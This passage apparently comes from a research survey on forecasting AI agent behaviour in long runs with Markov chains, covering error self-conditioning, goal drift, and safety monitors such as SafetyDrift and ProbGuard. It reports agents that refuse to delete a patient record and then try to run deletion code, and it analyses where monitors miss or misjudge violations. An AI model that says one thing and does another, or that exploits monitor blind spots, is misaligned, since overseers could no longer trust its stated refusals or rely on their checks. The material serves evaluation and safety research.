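The experiment also can't show by itself how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary runs. An agent that makes a mistake on 1% of turns will have made about one by turn 100, so its accuracy after a half-wrong history describes a situation it will almost never be in. A forecast has to weight each history by how often it occurs:

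P(correct at turn n) = Σₑ P(e earlier errors) × P(correct at turn n | e earlier errors)

Edited histories supply the second factor in each term, but only natural runs can supply the first.

### Which forecasts self-conditioning changes

Self-conditioning has no effect on the chance of a run without any mistakes, because that chance is the product of the success rates at each step when all earlier steps were correct. Something else must therefore explain why Qwen3-32B has difficulty getting past 15 turns without a mistake.

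Self-conditioning matters when a run continues after a mistake, as most agent runs do. Suppose an agent's chance of a mistake at each step is 1%, plus half the share of its earlier steps that were wrong. It gets through 100 steps without a mistake 37% of the time, the same as with a constant 1% error rate. But the average number of mistakes per run rises from 1 to 1.9, and runs with at least one mistake average three instead of 1.6. ChainSWE showed a similar pattern, with a much larger drop in single bugs fixed than in whole chains fixed.

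The same reasoning applies to harm. If leaking one password makes an agent more likely to leak another, the expected number of leaks goes up, but the chance of at least one leak stays the same. That chance rises only if something less serious makes leaks more likely, as with the agent that had a false belief in its notes. An evaluator who wants to know whether harm will happen at all should therefore add ordinary mistakes to the history and count harmful actions.

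### Reasoning before answering

Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3 models in thinking mode. These models had been trained to write out their reasoning before answering, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many of the earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may direct a model towards right answers and away from likely continuations. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which may have weakened the influence of those turns. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models never referred to their earlier answers, so presumably they recalculated the total from the list of words. That is possible in this task because the words stay in the context, but an agent that has overwritten the only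 copy of a file can't start again in the same way.

Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step, a method called chain of thought, did not have the same effect. Their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. This test is harder to interpret because the edited history needs reasoning as well as answers. Sinha and colleagues generated flawed reasoning to match the wrong answers, since correct reasoning would have contradicted them. They couldn't leave the old reasoning out, because the models then stopped reasoning altogether.

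Asking models at each turn to verify their previous total before adding the next number helped only a little. The Gemma models did better at first but used up their context sooner, and then their accuracy collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check. Chen and colleagues cite a similar finding, that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside evidence.

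### Repeated mistakes in agent benchmarks

Adding up numbers is very different from what agents usually do, so Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in three agent benchmarks. They read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and picked out those in which the agent repeated its earlier mistakes until the run failed. By their estimate, these made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld, which sets household tasks in a simulated home, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In one of these WebShop runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

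Sinha and colleagues warn that judging whether a step was correct is subjective in these tasks. A more serious problem is that a repeated mistake may have the same cause each time. An agent that can't work out how a site's search function behaves will keep failing at it, whether or not the earlier failures are in its context. So the percentages are better read as an upper estimate of how many failures involve self-conditioning. To find out how many do, someone would have to delete the failed attempts from the context, leave the shopping site as it is, and see whether the agent tries something else.

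### Changing the record of a repeated game

History can also change how a model treats others. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had two or three copies of a model play up to 500 rounds of a game. In each of the four games they used, a player gains in the short run by not cooperating, but everyone does better if everyone cooperates. They varied how many past rounds the players could see, from none to 80. Cooperation declined as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed high in the other ten.

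These are the average cooperation rates for four of the seven models in one of the games, the Trust Game:

| Model | No rounds visible | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.4% | 0.1% | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.2% | 100.0% | 50.8% | 32.8% | 6.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3.4% | 82.8% | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 5.3% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 90.2% | 98.3% |

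An evaluator who tested Llama-3.3-70B with one visible round would expect it to always cooperate, but it hardly ever cooperates with 80 visible rounds. The same forecast would be right for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B.

A longer record contains more text and more reasons for distrust. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in view but replaced the oldest 78 with invented records in which both players cooperated. The prompt stayed the same length, and cooperation rose substantially in all five models they tested. Cooperation recovered less when they left in more real rounds. The content of the record, rather than its length, therefore caused much of the decline in cooperation.

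This result differs from self-conditioning because the invented records changed the partner's moves as well as the model's own. Someone who sees 78 rounds of cooperation has a good reason to trust the partner, so the models may have been responding sensibly to false evidence instead of copying their own past behaviour. Changing only one player's past moves would help separate these explanations. Liu and colleagues also measured cooperation over whole games, in which each choice could influence later ones, so the recovery differs from the effect on a single next move by an unknown amount.

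Another experiment paired a player who could see two past rounds with one who could see 80. Both had played the same rounds, but in the Trust Game the Llama-4-Scout player with the longer memory cooperated 28 percentage points less. A coarse state for such agents would have to include how often each player had defected and how much of that history the agent could still see.

Long histories also made the outcome less predictable. In the Public Goods Game, Llama-4-Scout cooperated 82.6% of the time when it could see two past rounds, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.2 percentage points. When it could see 80 rounds, it cooperated 45.8% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 24 points. Each setting had only three runs, but a spread that wide suggests that early moves led the games to different outcomes, in which case the average is a poor forecast for any one game.

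Reasoning often made things worse here, in contrast to the thinking models in the running-total task. With 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B always cooperated in the Trust Game when it answered directly, but only 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first. Liu and colleagues chose that game because it showed the largest effect for that model. In the Public Goods Game, by contrast, Gemma-3-12B earned an average of 1.29 per round with reasoning and 1.00 without, which is the payoff when nobody contributes. One likely reason for the difference from the running-total task is that a model can work out a sum afresh without its old answers, but old defections, which the reasoning often listed, are relevant to whether a partner deserves trust.

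Further training can remove the effect. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits, all from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, which the training had not included. Since 98% of the selected examples ended in cooperation, the training may have taught the model to cooperate regardless of history. Either way, a measurement of history dependence applies only to the version of the model the evaluator tested.

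### One instruction, whole or in pieces

Users rarely say everything they want in their first message. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured the effect of giving a model the same information over several messages instead of one. They split each of 600 instructions from existing benchmarks into short pieces. One problem about making snowballs became a general question about when a boy would be ready for a snowball fight, followed by separate messages with the number he needs, how fast he makes them and how fast they melt. Another model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn.

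The tests covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, database queries and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average scores were 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces. GPT-4.1, for example, wrote the correct database query 93.0% of the time from the original instruction and 46.0% from the pieces. When the models received all the pieces at once, as a list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the wording of the pieces wasn't the main problem.

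Most of the loss was in reliability. Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times and compared good runs (the 90th percentile) with bad ones (the 10th percentile). The good runs scored only 16% lower in the multi-turn version, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Turning down the models' randomness did little to close the multi-turn gap. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's gap was 2.8 points when it received the whole instruction at once and around 30 points when the instruction came in pieces. Small differences early in a conversation seem to grow into large ones later.

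Part of the drop comes from missing information rather than history, since a model that answers after the first message has to guess the rest. But the models also still built on their early guesses after receiving the missing facts. Laban and Hayashi tested two remedies on GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. In one, the user restated every piece in a final message, and in the other, the user repeated all the earlier pieces at every turn.

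| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All pieces, one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece per turn | 50.4% | 59.1% |
| One piece per turn, all restated at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8% | 65.3% |

The second and fourth rows come closest to an edited-history test. The last message contains all the information in both rows, but it follows a long conversation only in the fourth. GPT-4o scored 14 points lower with that conversation in its context, even though it had already had several chances to answer. A coarse state such as "has received all the requirements" therefore covers agents with quite different chances of success. To distinguish them, the state would also have to record whether the agent had already committed to an answer based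 on a wrong guess.

The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, keeping 64% and 61% of their single-message performance. Their replies were a third longer on average, and Laban and Hayashi found that longer replies tended to contain more unfounded assumptions. So thinking models' immunity in the running-total task doesn't extend to every kind of history. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and the drop may differ in newer ones.

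Many agent benchmarks state the whole task in the first message, so their success rates are likely to be too high for users who explain what they want as they go along. The problem can appear even in a short conversation. In an experiment that split instructions into two to eight pieces, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two.

### Goal drift and lost constraints

Both an agent's accuracy and its aims can change over a run. Goal drift is a gradual move away from the goal the user set. Chen and colleagues treat it as a loss of coherence. In their sense, an agent is coherent when its actions stay consistent with a single, evolving picture of the goal and the plan. A short test that begins with a freshly stated goal ends before drift can develop.

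Drift could happen because the instruction has disappeared from the context, or because it is still there but has less influence after hundreds of later steps. To tell these causes apart, an evaluator can keep the instruction in place, add to the history a record of actions that served some other purpose, and observe the agent's next action. If the agent continues to pursue that other purpose, the coarse state has to record the agent's recent actions as well as whether the instruction is present.

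Laban and Hayashi's results suggest that reminders may not be a sufficient remedy. Repeating every earlier instruction at each turn raised GPT-4o's score only from 59.1% to 65.3%. The faulty work was still in the context along with the reminder. Laban and Hayashi scored their tasks on correct answers, though, and repetition might work better for a simple prohibition.

Compaction can remove an instruction. On *SWE-Marathon*, a benchmark of very long software tasks, none of the 71 runs that used compaction succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. If compaction were unrelated to success and the runs were independent, a result like that would occur about one time in 700. But Peng and colleagues point out that compaction may only be a sign of trouble. A stuck agent produces more text and fills its context sooner, so failing runs would need compaction more often even if the summaries were perfect.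 The figures also measure only whether tasks succeeded, and an agent can fail a task without breaking any rule.

Peng and colleagues suggest giving an agent the same sequence of simple operations under three conditions: with its full history, with periodic compaction, and with a clean restart. To test for lost safety constraints, an evaluator could add a fourth condition in which the software copies the constraints word for word into each summary. If agents violate the constraints more often after ordinary compaction but not when the constraints are copied, the missing text is the likely cause. In that case, the coarse state needs a label for whether each constraint is still in the context.

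Such a test needs many trials because breaches may be rare even when the constraint is gone. In the made-up example from the theory section, the chance of a breach was 0.1% per step with the instruction in place and 2% without it. With 100 single-step trials in each condition, there is a 13% chance of seeing no breaches even when the instruction is missing. With 1,000 trials in each, the expected number of breaches is one with the instruction and 20 without it, so the two conditions would be easy to tell apart.

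### Refusing and then acting

A safety test often ends when the model refuses a harmful request, but an agent may keep running after the refusal. In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) examined what agents do next. They gave seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. Each run had a limit of ten turns.

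One of the four tasks, deleting a patient's record for fun, was plainly malicious. Two offered a moral excuse for tampering with data, such as inflating a company's profits to save jobs, and the fourth was a harmless calculation. In one run on the malicious task, the agent first refused, explaining that the deletion would be unethical and illegal. It then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would delete the record. Yu and colleagues saw similar sequences in several models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1.

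Yu and colleagues score each run twice, once for whether the text expresses the right attitude and once for whether the actions do, and subtract the second score from the first. The difference shows that words and actions disagree somewhere in the run, but they note that it doesn't directly measure drift over time. The scoring is strict, since any use of a tool counts against an agent on the malicious and moral-excuse tasks. An agent that only opens the database gets the same action score as one that tries to delete the record.

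The study doesn't edit the history, so it can't show that earlier turns caused the later action. The software may have contributed, because it required tool calls in a strict format and recorded replies in any other format as failures. That might push a model that has refused in plain text towards using a tool. An evaluator could test this by restarting the agent just after its refusal, with and without the format requirement. A third version could delete the refusal. Four tasks are too few to estimate how often refusal turns into action elsewhere.

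Even a few such runs show that a Markov model of an agent should not treat "has refused" as an end state unless the software really stops there. Suppose an agent always refuses on its first turn, then has a 5% chance of attempting the harmful action on each of the nine remaining turns. A test that stops at the refusal would give a risk of zero, but the chance of at least one attempt over the whole run is 37%. The coarse state needs to record both that the agent has refused and that it still has access to the tools. It would also help to record what the agent has done since refusing, because reading the database may make deletion more likely.

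The harmless task produced a different failure. One agent calculated the average profit correctly within a few turns, then repeated the same calculation until it reached the turn limit. Its later actions depended on whether it treated the task as finished, which a label such as "has the right answer" does not record.

### Whether a clean context restores the Markov assumption

The experiments support regularly clearing the agent's context, or removing the mistakes from it, only under particular conditions. If history does its damage through the context, either change would let each short stretch of work start clean, as a short test does, and the evaluator could multiply the results.

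Removing older turns from the history works best in the running-total task. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B see only the most recent turns, and it performed better as they made this window smaller. They point out that the method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. But if that total is wrong, the model may add each new number correctly and still finish with the wrong answer, because no later turn contains evidence of the original mistake.

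An agent's behaviour can still depend on its history when its context window is short. If an agent can see the last N turns and has no other memory, its next answer can depend on all of them, so its answers may form a chain of order N. A mistake can also influence the agent for more than N turns, because it can cause another mistake before it drops out of view. For example, the agent in the first section, whose steps are either right or wrong, needs to see only its latest step, yet its errors still cluster.

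In other tasks, clearing the context removes information the agent needs. A model that has received an instruction in pieces can't complete the task from the last piece alone. The second row of the table on split instructions shows how well a model could do from a clean context if someone restated everything correctly. GPT-4o scored almost as well there as it did with the original wording. In a long run, the agent usually writes the restatement itself, and it may include its early wrong guess as if it were a requirement.

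Clearing an agent's context can also change its behaviour, not necessarily for the better. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 0.2% of the time with no history, less than with 80 rounds of history. Inserting a false record of cooperation made models cooperate more, but an agent that handles payments should remember that a supplier has cheated it before. Replacing an agent's history is safe only if the deleted events are irrelevant to the right decision.

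An agent's history can also persist outside its context. In ChainSWE, agents started with fresh conversations but still inherited their own faulty patches. Restoring the files would remove such faults but might also discard good work, and it can't undo actions such as sending an email.

An evaluator can still use results from tests that give the agent a fresh context at every stage if the product does the same. If the product carries over a summary instead, the test of each stage should start from summaries the agent wrote in its own earlier runs, including the bad ones.

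## Markov chains fitted to records of agent runs

Editing an agent's history takes a separate experiment for every event that might matter. Ordinary runs are easier to use as evidence because each one already leaves a record of what the agent did and in what order. An evaluator with a few hundred records can fit a Markov chain to them and calculate the chance of success or harm after any number of steps, including more steps than any recorded run took. The calculation is short and exact, but choosing state labels that make the chain a fair description of the agent is much harder. A chain can pass the usual statistical tests even if its labels leave out something important.

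### From a record to a chain

The method uses an absorbing Markov chain, which has end states, such as success and failure, that a run never leaves. The evaluator first labels every step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* describes TraceToChain, a system that does this automatically. TraceToChain groups steps with similar features, such as the tool used, the error code and whether the step was a retry. It tries several numbers of groups and keeps the number that gives the most clearly separated groups. Each group becomes a label, such as "plan", "tool call" or "retry".

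The evaluator then counts how often each label leads to each other label, to success and to failure. Suppose the records contain 40 visits to "retry", none of which led straight to failure. Dividing the counts by 40 would give failure a probability of zero, which is too confident after 40 visits. TraceToChain therefore adds one to every count, a correction called Laplace smoothing:

P(i to j) = (count of moves from i to j + 1) / (visits to i + m + 2)

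Here m is the number of labels, and the 2 stands for the two end states. With five labels, the chance of going from "retry" to failure becomes 1/47, or 2.1%. If a run stops before it succeeds or fails, perhaps at a time limit, its moves between labels still count, but it adds no move to an end state.

Smoothing has little effect on the estimates for common moves, but for rare ones, including rare harms, the evaluator's choice of smoothing can determine the whole estimate. If smoothing gives an agent a 2.1% risk of failure at each of 50 steps, its predicted failure rate over the run is 66%, even though nobody has ever seen it fail from that label. Without smoothing, the estimated risk from the same records would be zero.

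### Solving the chain

Put the probabilities of moving between labels in a matrix Q, and the chance of immediate success from each label in a column r. Let s be a row with a one for the starting label and zeros elsewhere. The chance of success by step d is

R(d) = s (I + Q + Q² + … + Qᵈ⁻¹) r = s (I − Qᵈ) N r, where N = (I − Q)⁻¹

and I is the identity matrix. Each term in the first sum is the chance that the run is still going after a certain number of steps and then succeeds at the next one. N is called the fundamental matrix, and it contains the average number of visits to each label before the run ends. As d grows, Qᵈ shrinks to nothing, so the chance of eventual success is s N r. This multiplies the average visits to each label by the chance of success per visit.

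With a single label, "working", the matrices become ordinary numbers. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 6% chance of succeeding and a 2% chance of failing, and otherwise carries on. N is 1/0.08, so runs last 12.5 steps on average, and the chance of eventual success is 12.5 × 0.06, or 75%. The chance of success within 10 steps is 0.75 × (1 − 0.92¹⁰), or 42%.

A second label, "stuck", extends the example. At each step, a working agent has an 8% chance of getting stuck and an 84% chance of continuing to work, and its chances of succeeding or failing are the same as before. A stuck agent has a 20% chance of returning to work, a 70% chance of staying stuck and a 10% chance of failing. The fundamental matrix gives an average of 9.4 working steps and 2.5 stuck steps per run, so the agent eventually succeeds in 56% of runs.

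The evaluator can also estimate the effect of a change without running the agent again. If a new tool got half of the stuck agents that would have failed at the next step working again, success would rise to 64%. This estimate assumes that agents that have been stuck then work as well as those that never were, which the experiments on edited histories give reason to doubt.

### Two tests of fit

TraceToChain accepts a chain only if it passes two tests. The order test asks whether the label before the current one helps to predict the next. It compares a first-order chain with a second-order chain by the Akaike information criterion (AIC), a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for each free probability:

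ΔAIC = 2(k₂ − k₁) − 2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁)

Here k is the number of free probabilities in each chain and ℓ is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded runs. The first-order chain passes if ΔAIC is above zero. With five labels and two end states, the first-order chain has 30 free probabilities and the second-order chain has 150. The second-order chain therefore has the lower AIC only if its log-likelihood is more than 120 higher.

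The first-passage test checks how well the chain predicts when runs succeed. Among successful runs, it compares the share that had succeeded by each step with the share the chain predicts. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test rejects the chain if the largest gap between the two shares at any step is too large to attribute to chance.

The first-passage test uses only successful runs, so it can miss a badly wrong success rate. An agent with a 6% chance of success and a 2% chance of failure at each step eventually succeeds in 75% of runs, while an agent with the two rates swapped succeeds in 25%. For both agents, every run has an 8% chance of ending at each step, so their successful runs have the same distribution of lengths and the test can't distinguish them.

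The tests also differ in how well they detect dependence on earlier states. In one simulation, the researchers generated 15 data sets from a second-order chain. The order test rejected all 15, and the first-passage test rejected none. Both tests accepted all 30 data sets from a first-order chain. The dependence in the second-order data was strong, with ΔAIC below −1,300 every time, so the simulation doesn't show how well the order test detects weaker dependence.

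### How well TraceToChain predicts unseen runs

To test prediction directly, the researchers then simulated 400 runs for each of seven agent designs, fitted a chain to half of each design's runs and compared its forecasts with the other half. For any number of steps up to 50, the forecast share of runs that had succeeded was within 5.3 percentage points of the actual share. Two random halves of 200 runs each often differ by about that much when the success rate is near 50%, so the forecasts were about as good as the data allowed.

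The simulated runs came from absorbing Markov chains with some noise added to each step's features, so the Markov assumption was true by design. The simulation designs imitate MAST, a published classification of failures in multi-agent systems, whose data lack the step-by-step features the method needs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* leaves the raw runs of SWE-bench and τ-bench, a test of agents in customer-service conversations, for later work. The 0.053 is therefore evidence that the software can recover a chain when one exists, but the simulations don't test whether agents behave like one.

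### Evidence from real records

In *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026), Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues fitted simpler models to recorded runs from twelve public data sets, including software, web and customer-service tasks. They labelled each state by the agent's latest activity, which gave between 7 and 43 states per data set. Knowing the previous activity removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one. Steps in real runs are therefore far from independent, but this figure doesn't show whether activities before the previous one also matter.

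Their models also replayed almost all unseen runs. On one customer-service benchmark, a single fitted model replayed the runs of four different language models perfectly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a run counts as replayed if every pair of consecutive activities has occurred before, and two agents can make the same kinds of move but fail at very different rates.

In the same study, Cho and colleagues also ran Alergia, an algorithm that starts with a separate state for every sequence of activities and merges states that are followed by similar activities. On the benchmark's telecom tasks, it ended with 75 states, compared with 43 when each state was defined by the latest activity alone. Alergia gave the higher count in five of the six data sets where both counts are available. The extra states suggest that the latest activity often leaves out relevant history, though some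 may be due to chance because the algorithm makes many comparisons.

TraceToChain fixes its labels before it counts transitions. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Alergia, because it can split one label into several hidden states when different histories lead to different futures. Alergia can only detect these differences if the records are large enough, though, and *ATLAS* fits each chain to 20 runs.

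The evaluator also has to check time-homogeneity, by comparing the moves out of the same label early and late in runs, for example how often an edit leads to a test in the first ten steps and after step 100. Changes in how often each label appears are not enough to rule out a time-homogeneous chain. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of nearly two million tool calls by coding agents working for real users, shows that agents often read and search files early in a run and commit or edit code near the end. A time-homogeneous chain can produce the same pattern because runs start from reading and end after committing.

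### How SafetyDrift carries exposure forward

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file at step 3 and sends an email at step 20. If the state only labels the latest action, it is the same at step 20 whether or not the agent read the file, and a chain would need to be of order 17 to connect the two events. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) solves this by including in the state the most sensitive data the agent has accessed so far and the most powerful kind of tool it has used. Neither value can fall, so the state at step 20 still reflects the file read at step 3.

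A third value records whether the agent's actions can be undone. Twelve rules sort the 60 possible combinations of the three values into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. An agent reaches the violated level when it has accessed sensitive data, used the network and done something irreversible.

The maximum values record exposure but not the order of events. Under the published rules, an agent that looks up a web page, reads a confidential file and then irreversibly overwrites a local file has committed a violation, even though no data has left the computer. The five levels lose more detail, because four rules lead to "mild". That level includes both an agent that has read sensitive data without using the network and one that has used the network but seen only ordinary internal data. These agents need different next steps to cause a leak, so the levels are unlikely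 to meet the lumpability condition.

Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, about nine times each. They estimated these probabilities from 2,375 transitions in 285 training runs:

| Present level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | – | – |
| Mild | – | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | – | – | 81% | 12% | 7% |
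| Critical | – | – | – | 93% | 7% |

An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step (95% interval 11% to 16%). Over five steps, the chain predicts a 46% chance of a violation for that agent, compared with 30% for an agent at the critical level.

Mild risk looks more dangerous than critical risk in the table because the table averages over different kinds of task. Many of the mild steps come from research and communication tasks, in which every run ended in a violation, while critical steps come from all four kinds. When Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate chain to each kind, violations were more likely from higher risk levels. In communication tasks, a mild level led to a violation within five steps 85% of the time, compared with less than 5% from any level in system administration and debugging.

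The chain also implies that every agent eventually commits a violation, because it has no end state for finishing the task safely. In the recorded data, however, 171 of the 357 runs ended without a violation. If an agent at the critical level had, say, a 14% chance of finishing at each step in addition to its 7% chance of a violation, its chance of ever committing a violation would be 7/21, or one third. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that agents finish and stop, and they base their warnings on the next few steps instead.

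### Whether the warnings depend on the run

SafetyDrift's monitor looks up the chance of a violation in the coming steps and raises an alarm if it exceeds a threshold. On 72 test runs, it caught 36 of 38 violations (95%), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms in 4 of the 34 safe runs (12%). A language model that judged each step separately caught 53% of violations and raised false alarms in 38% of safe runs.

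A much simpler rule, raising an alarm at the start of every data handling or communication task, would have done about as well as the chain. In the full data, these tasks account for 180 of the 186 violations and only 20 of the 171 safe runs, so the rule would catch 97% of violations and raise false alarms in 12% of safe runs. The monitor's rates are 95% and 12%. The monitor's result is good evidence that some kinds of task are riskier than others, but weak evidence that the chain can predict which runs of the same task will go wrong.

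Other predictors of failure may have the same weakness. They are often measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failing run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Cho and colleagues report values of up to 0.94 for predicting failure from a run's activities. But *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites a predictor that reaches 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified using only properties of the task. It recommends using repeated runs of the same task to separate task difficulty from run-level failure.

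The violation labels are also uncertain. SafetyDrift labels runs by the tools the agent used, which doesn't reveal whether the agent removed private details before sending an email. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that this may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

### SafetyDrift's own check of the Markov assumption

Dhodapkar and Pishori tested how well chains of different orders predict the next risk level. The first-order chain was right 75.3% of the time, the second-order chain 81.6% and the third-order chain 83.6%. A chi-squared test rejected the first-order assumption (p < 0.001). They kept the first-order chain because it is faster and the gains from higher orders were modest. A monitor based on the second-order chain also had the same detection and false-alarm rates as the first-order monitor.

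Accuracy is a poor guide here. In every row of the table, the most likely next level is the current one, so the first-order chain always predicts no change. Its 75.3% accuracy is just the share of steps at which the level stayed the same. A chain could put the risk of a violation at 1% or 13% and have the same accuracy. Accuracy rose by seven points when Dhodapkar and Pishori removed data sensitivity from the state, perhaps partly because coarser labels change less often. Despite this gain, they kept data sensitivity because a leak can't be defined without it.

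The identical alarm rates are reassuring if the only aim is to decide when to interrupt an agent. A risk estimate also needs accurate probabilities, and matching alarm rates don't establish that, because two chains can give quite different probabilities that fall on the same side of a threshold. To check the probabilities, an evaluator could take new runs of one kind of task that reach the mild level, measure the share in which the agent commits a violation within five steps, and compare it with the chain's forecast.

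### ProbGuard's expert-chosen states

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) has experts define the state through yes-or-no questions about safety. For a household robot that must not leave a stove unattended, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for longer than a set time. Three questions give at most eight states, and the experts rule out impossible states and transitions. The method smooths only the remaining transitions, so it doesn't assign probability to a risk that the rules of the domain exclude.

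The third question adds history to the state, much as SafetyDrift's maximum values do. For traffic rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds, ProbGuard also adds a countdown to the state. A first-order chain can then predict a missed deadline without a record of the previous hundred moments.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard in seven driving scenarios, on a driving system with no language model. ProbGuard intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls below a threshold, and it warned before every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, it raised no false alarms in safe scenarios and warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before violations. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at a threshold of 0.7, but at that threshold ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario, so its alarms did not distinguish unsafe scenarios from safe ones.

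The household tests used GPT-4o-mini. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs ended unsafely and the other 59.4% completed the task. When ProbGuard could halt the agent, both figures fell, and the size of each fall indicates which runs it stopped:

| Threshold | Fall in unsafe runs | Fall in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 28% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 94% | 82% |

ProbGuard stopped unsafe runs only slightly more often than safe ones. The four settings correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.63. Warning the agent worked better than halting it. At a threshold of 0.9, agents that received a written warning ended unsafely in 14.1% of runs and completed 47.7% of tasks.

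The forecasts may have suffered from a lack of data. Wang and colleagues fitted each chain to 30 runs. They calculate that guaranteeing, with 95% confidence, that a household chain's probabilities are within 10 percentage points of their true values would take from 530 to about 100,000 runs. That guarantee covers only sampling error. If the experts leave out a question that matters, more runs will not correct the forecast. Wang and colleagues also name the Markov assumption as a main threat to their results.

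### What a passed test shows

A chain can pass a test because there is too little data to reveal its faults. With 100 successful runs, the first-passage test rejects a chain only if the predicted and recorded curves differ by about 14 percentage points or more at some step. The order test has a similar limit. In SafetyDrift, the second-order chain raised the average log-likelihood by 0.085 per step over the first-order chain. It has at most 80 more free probabilities, so with all 2,375 transitions the order test would easily reject the first-order chain. With fewer than about 900 transitions, or about 110 runs, the test could have missed the same second-order dependence.

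More data don't help if the labels omit the relevant history. In the earlier example of an agent that writes a false belief into its notes, the order test can't detect the effect of that history, because every run still going has the same label at every step.

The Chapman–Kolmogorov check can find some of what the order test misses. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies both kinds of check to states inferred from language models' reasoning. It uses shuffled sequences to estimate how far the predicted and measured two-step probabilities would differ by chance. The same procedure would work on the labels of an agent's run.

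Choosing the labels after seeing the data makes a pass less convincing. If an evaluator tries ten sets of labels, all of them wrong, and each has a 20% chance of passing, at least one will pass 89% of the time. TraceToChain guards against this by choosing its labels from one half of the runs and testing them on the other. SafetyDrift also held back a fifth of its runs, but with about nine runs of each task, most tasks probably appear in both parts. Its test therefore measures how well it predicts new runs of familiar tasks, while a company usually wants predictions for new tasks.

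If a chain fails, the evaluator can add labels or use a hidden Markov model. *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) applies a hidden Markov model to Claude and OpenAI models answering series of benchmark questions. The hidden state represents the condition of the session, which affects the chance of a right answer. The results suggest that treating the answers as independent makes reliability estimates overconfident, because failures clustered in a few bad stretches carry less information than the same number of separate failures.

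A chain's forecasts are least reliable beyond the length of the recorded runs, whatever tests the chain has passed. If the agent has a 6% chance of success and a 2% chance of failure per step, and every record stops at step 10, 42% of runs will have succeeded by then and 14% will have failed. The chain's forecast of 75% eventual success assumes that the remaining 43% will succeed and fail in the same proportions. But the records are equally consistent with eventual success of 42%, if the remaining runs are all on tasks the agent can't do, and 86%, if they only need more time.

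Longer runs may also enter states that short ones never reach. SafetyDrift's longest run had 25 steps, so its records are unlikely to show what an agent does after several compactions, and no calculation with the fundamental matrix can supply the missing probabilities. An evaluator can at least measure the error on moderately longer runs by fitting the chain to runs of up to 25 steps and comparing its forecasts with complete 100-step runs on different tasks.

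## Long runs observed in simulations, live tests and deployment

Some states appear only in long runs, so finding them requires letting agents work for hours or days. Researchers have done this in simulations, and in 2026 OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute described long runs in which agents could reach real systems. Many of the failures followed a single misreading or obstacle that a short test could easily have left out.

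### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has language models run a small vending machine business. The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices, and directs a second agent that stocks the machine and collects the cash. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, which usually takes five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The model's context holds only the latest 30,000 tokens, but the agent can keep notes outside it.

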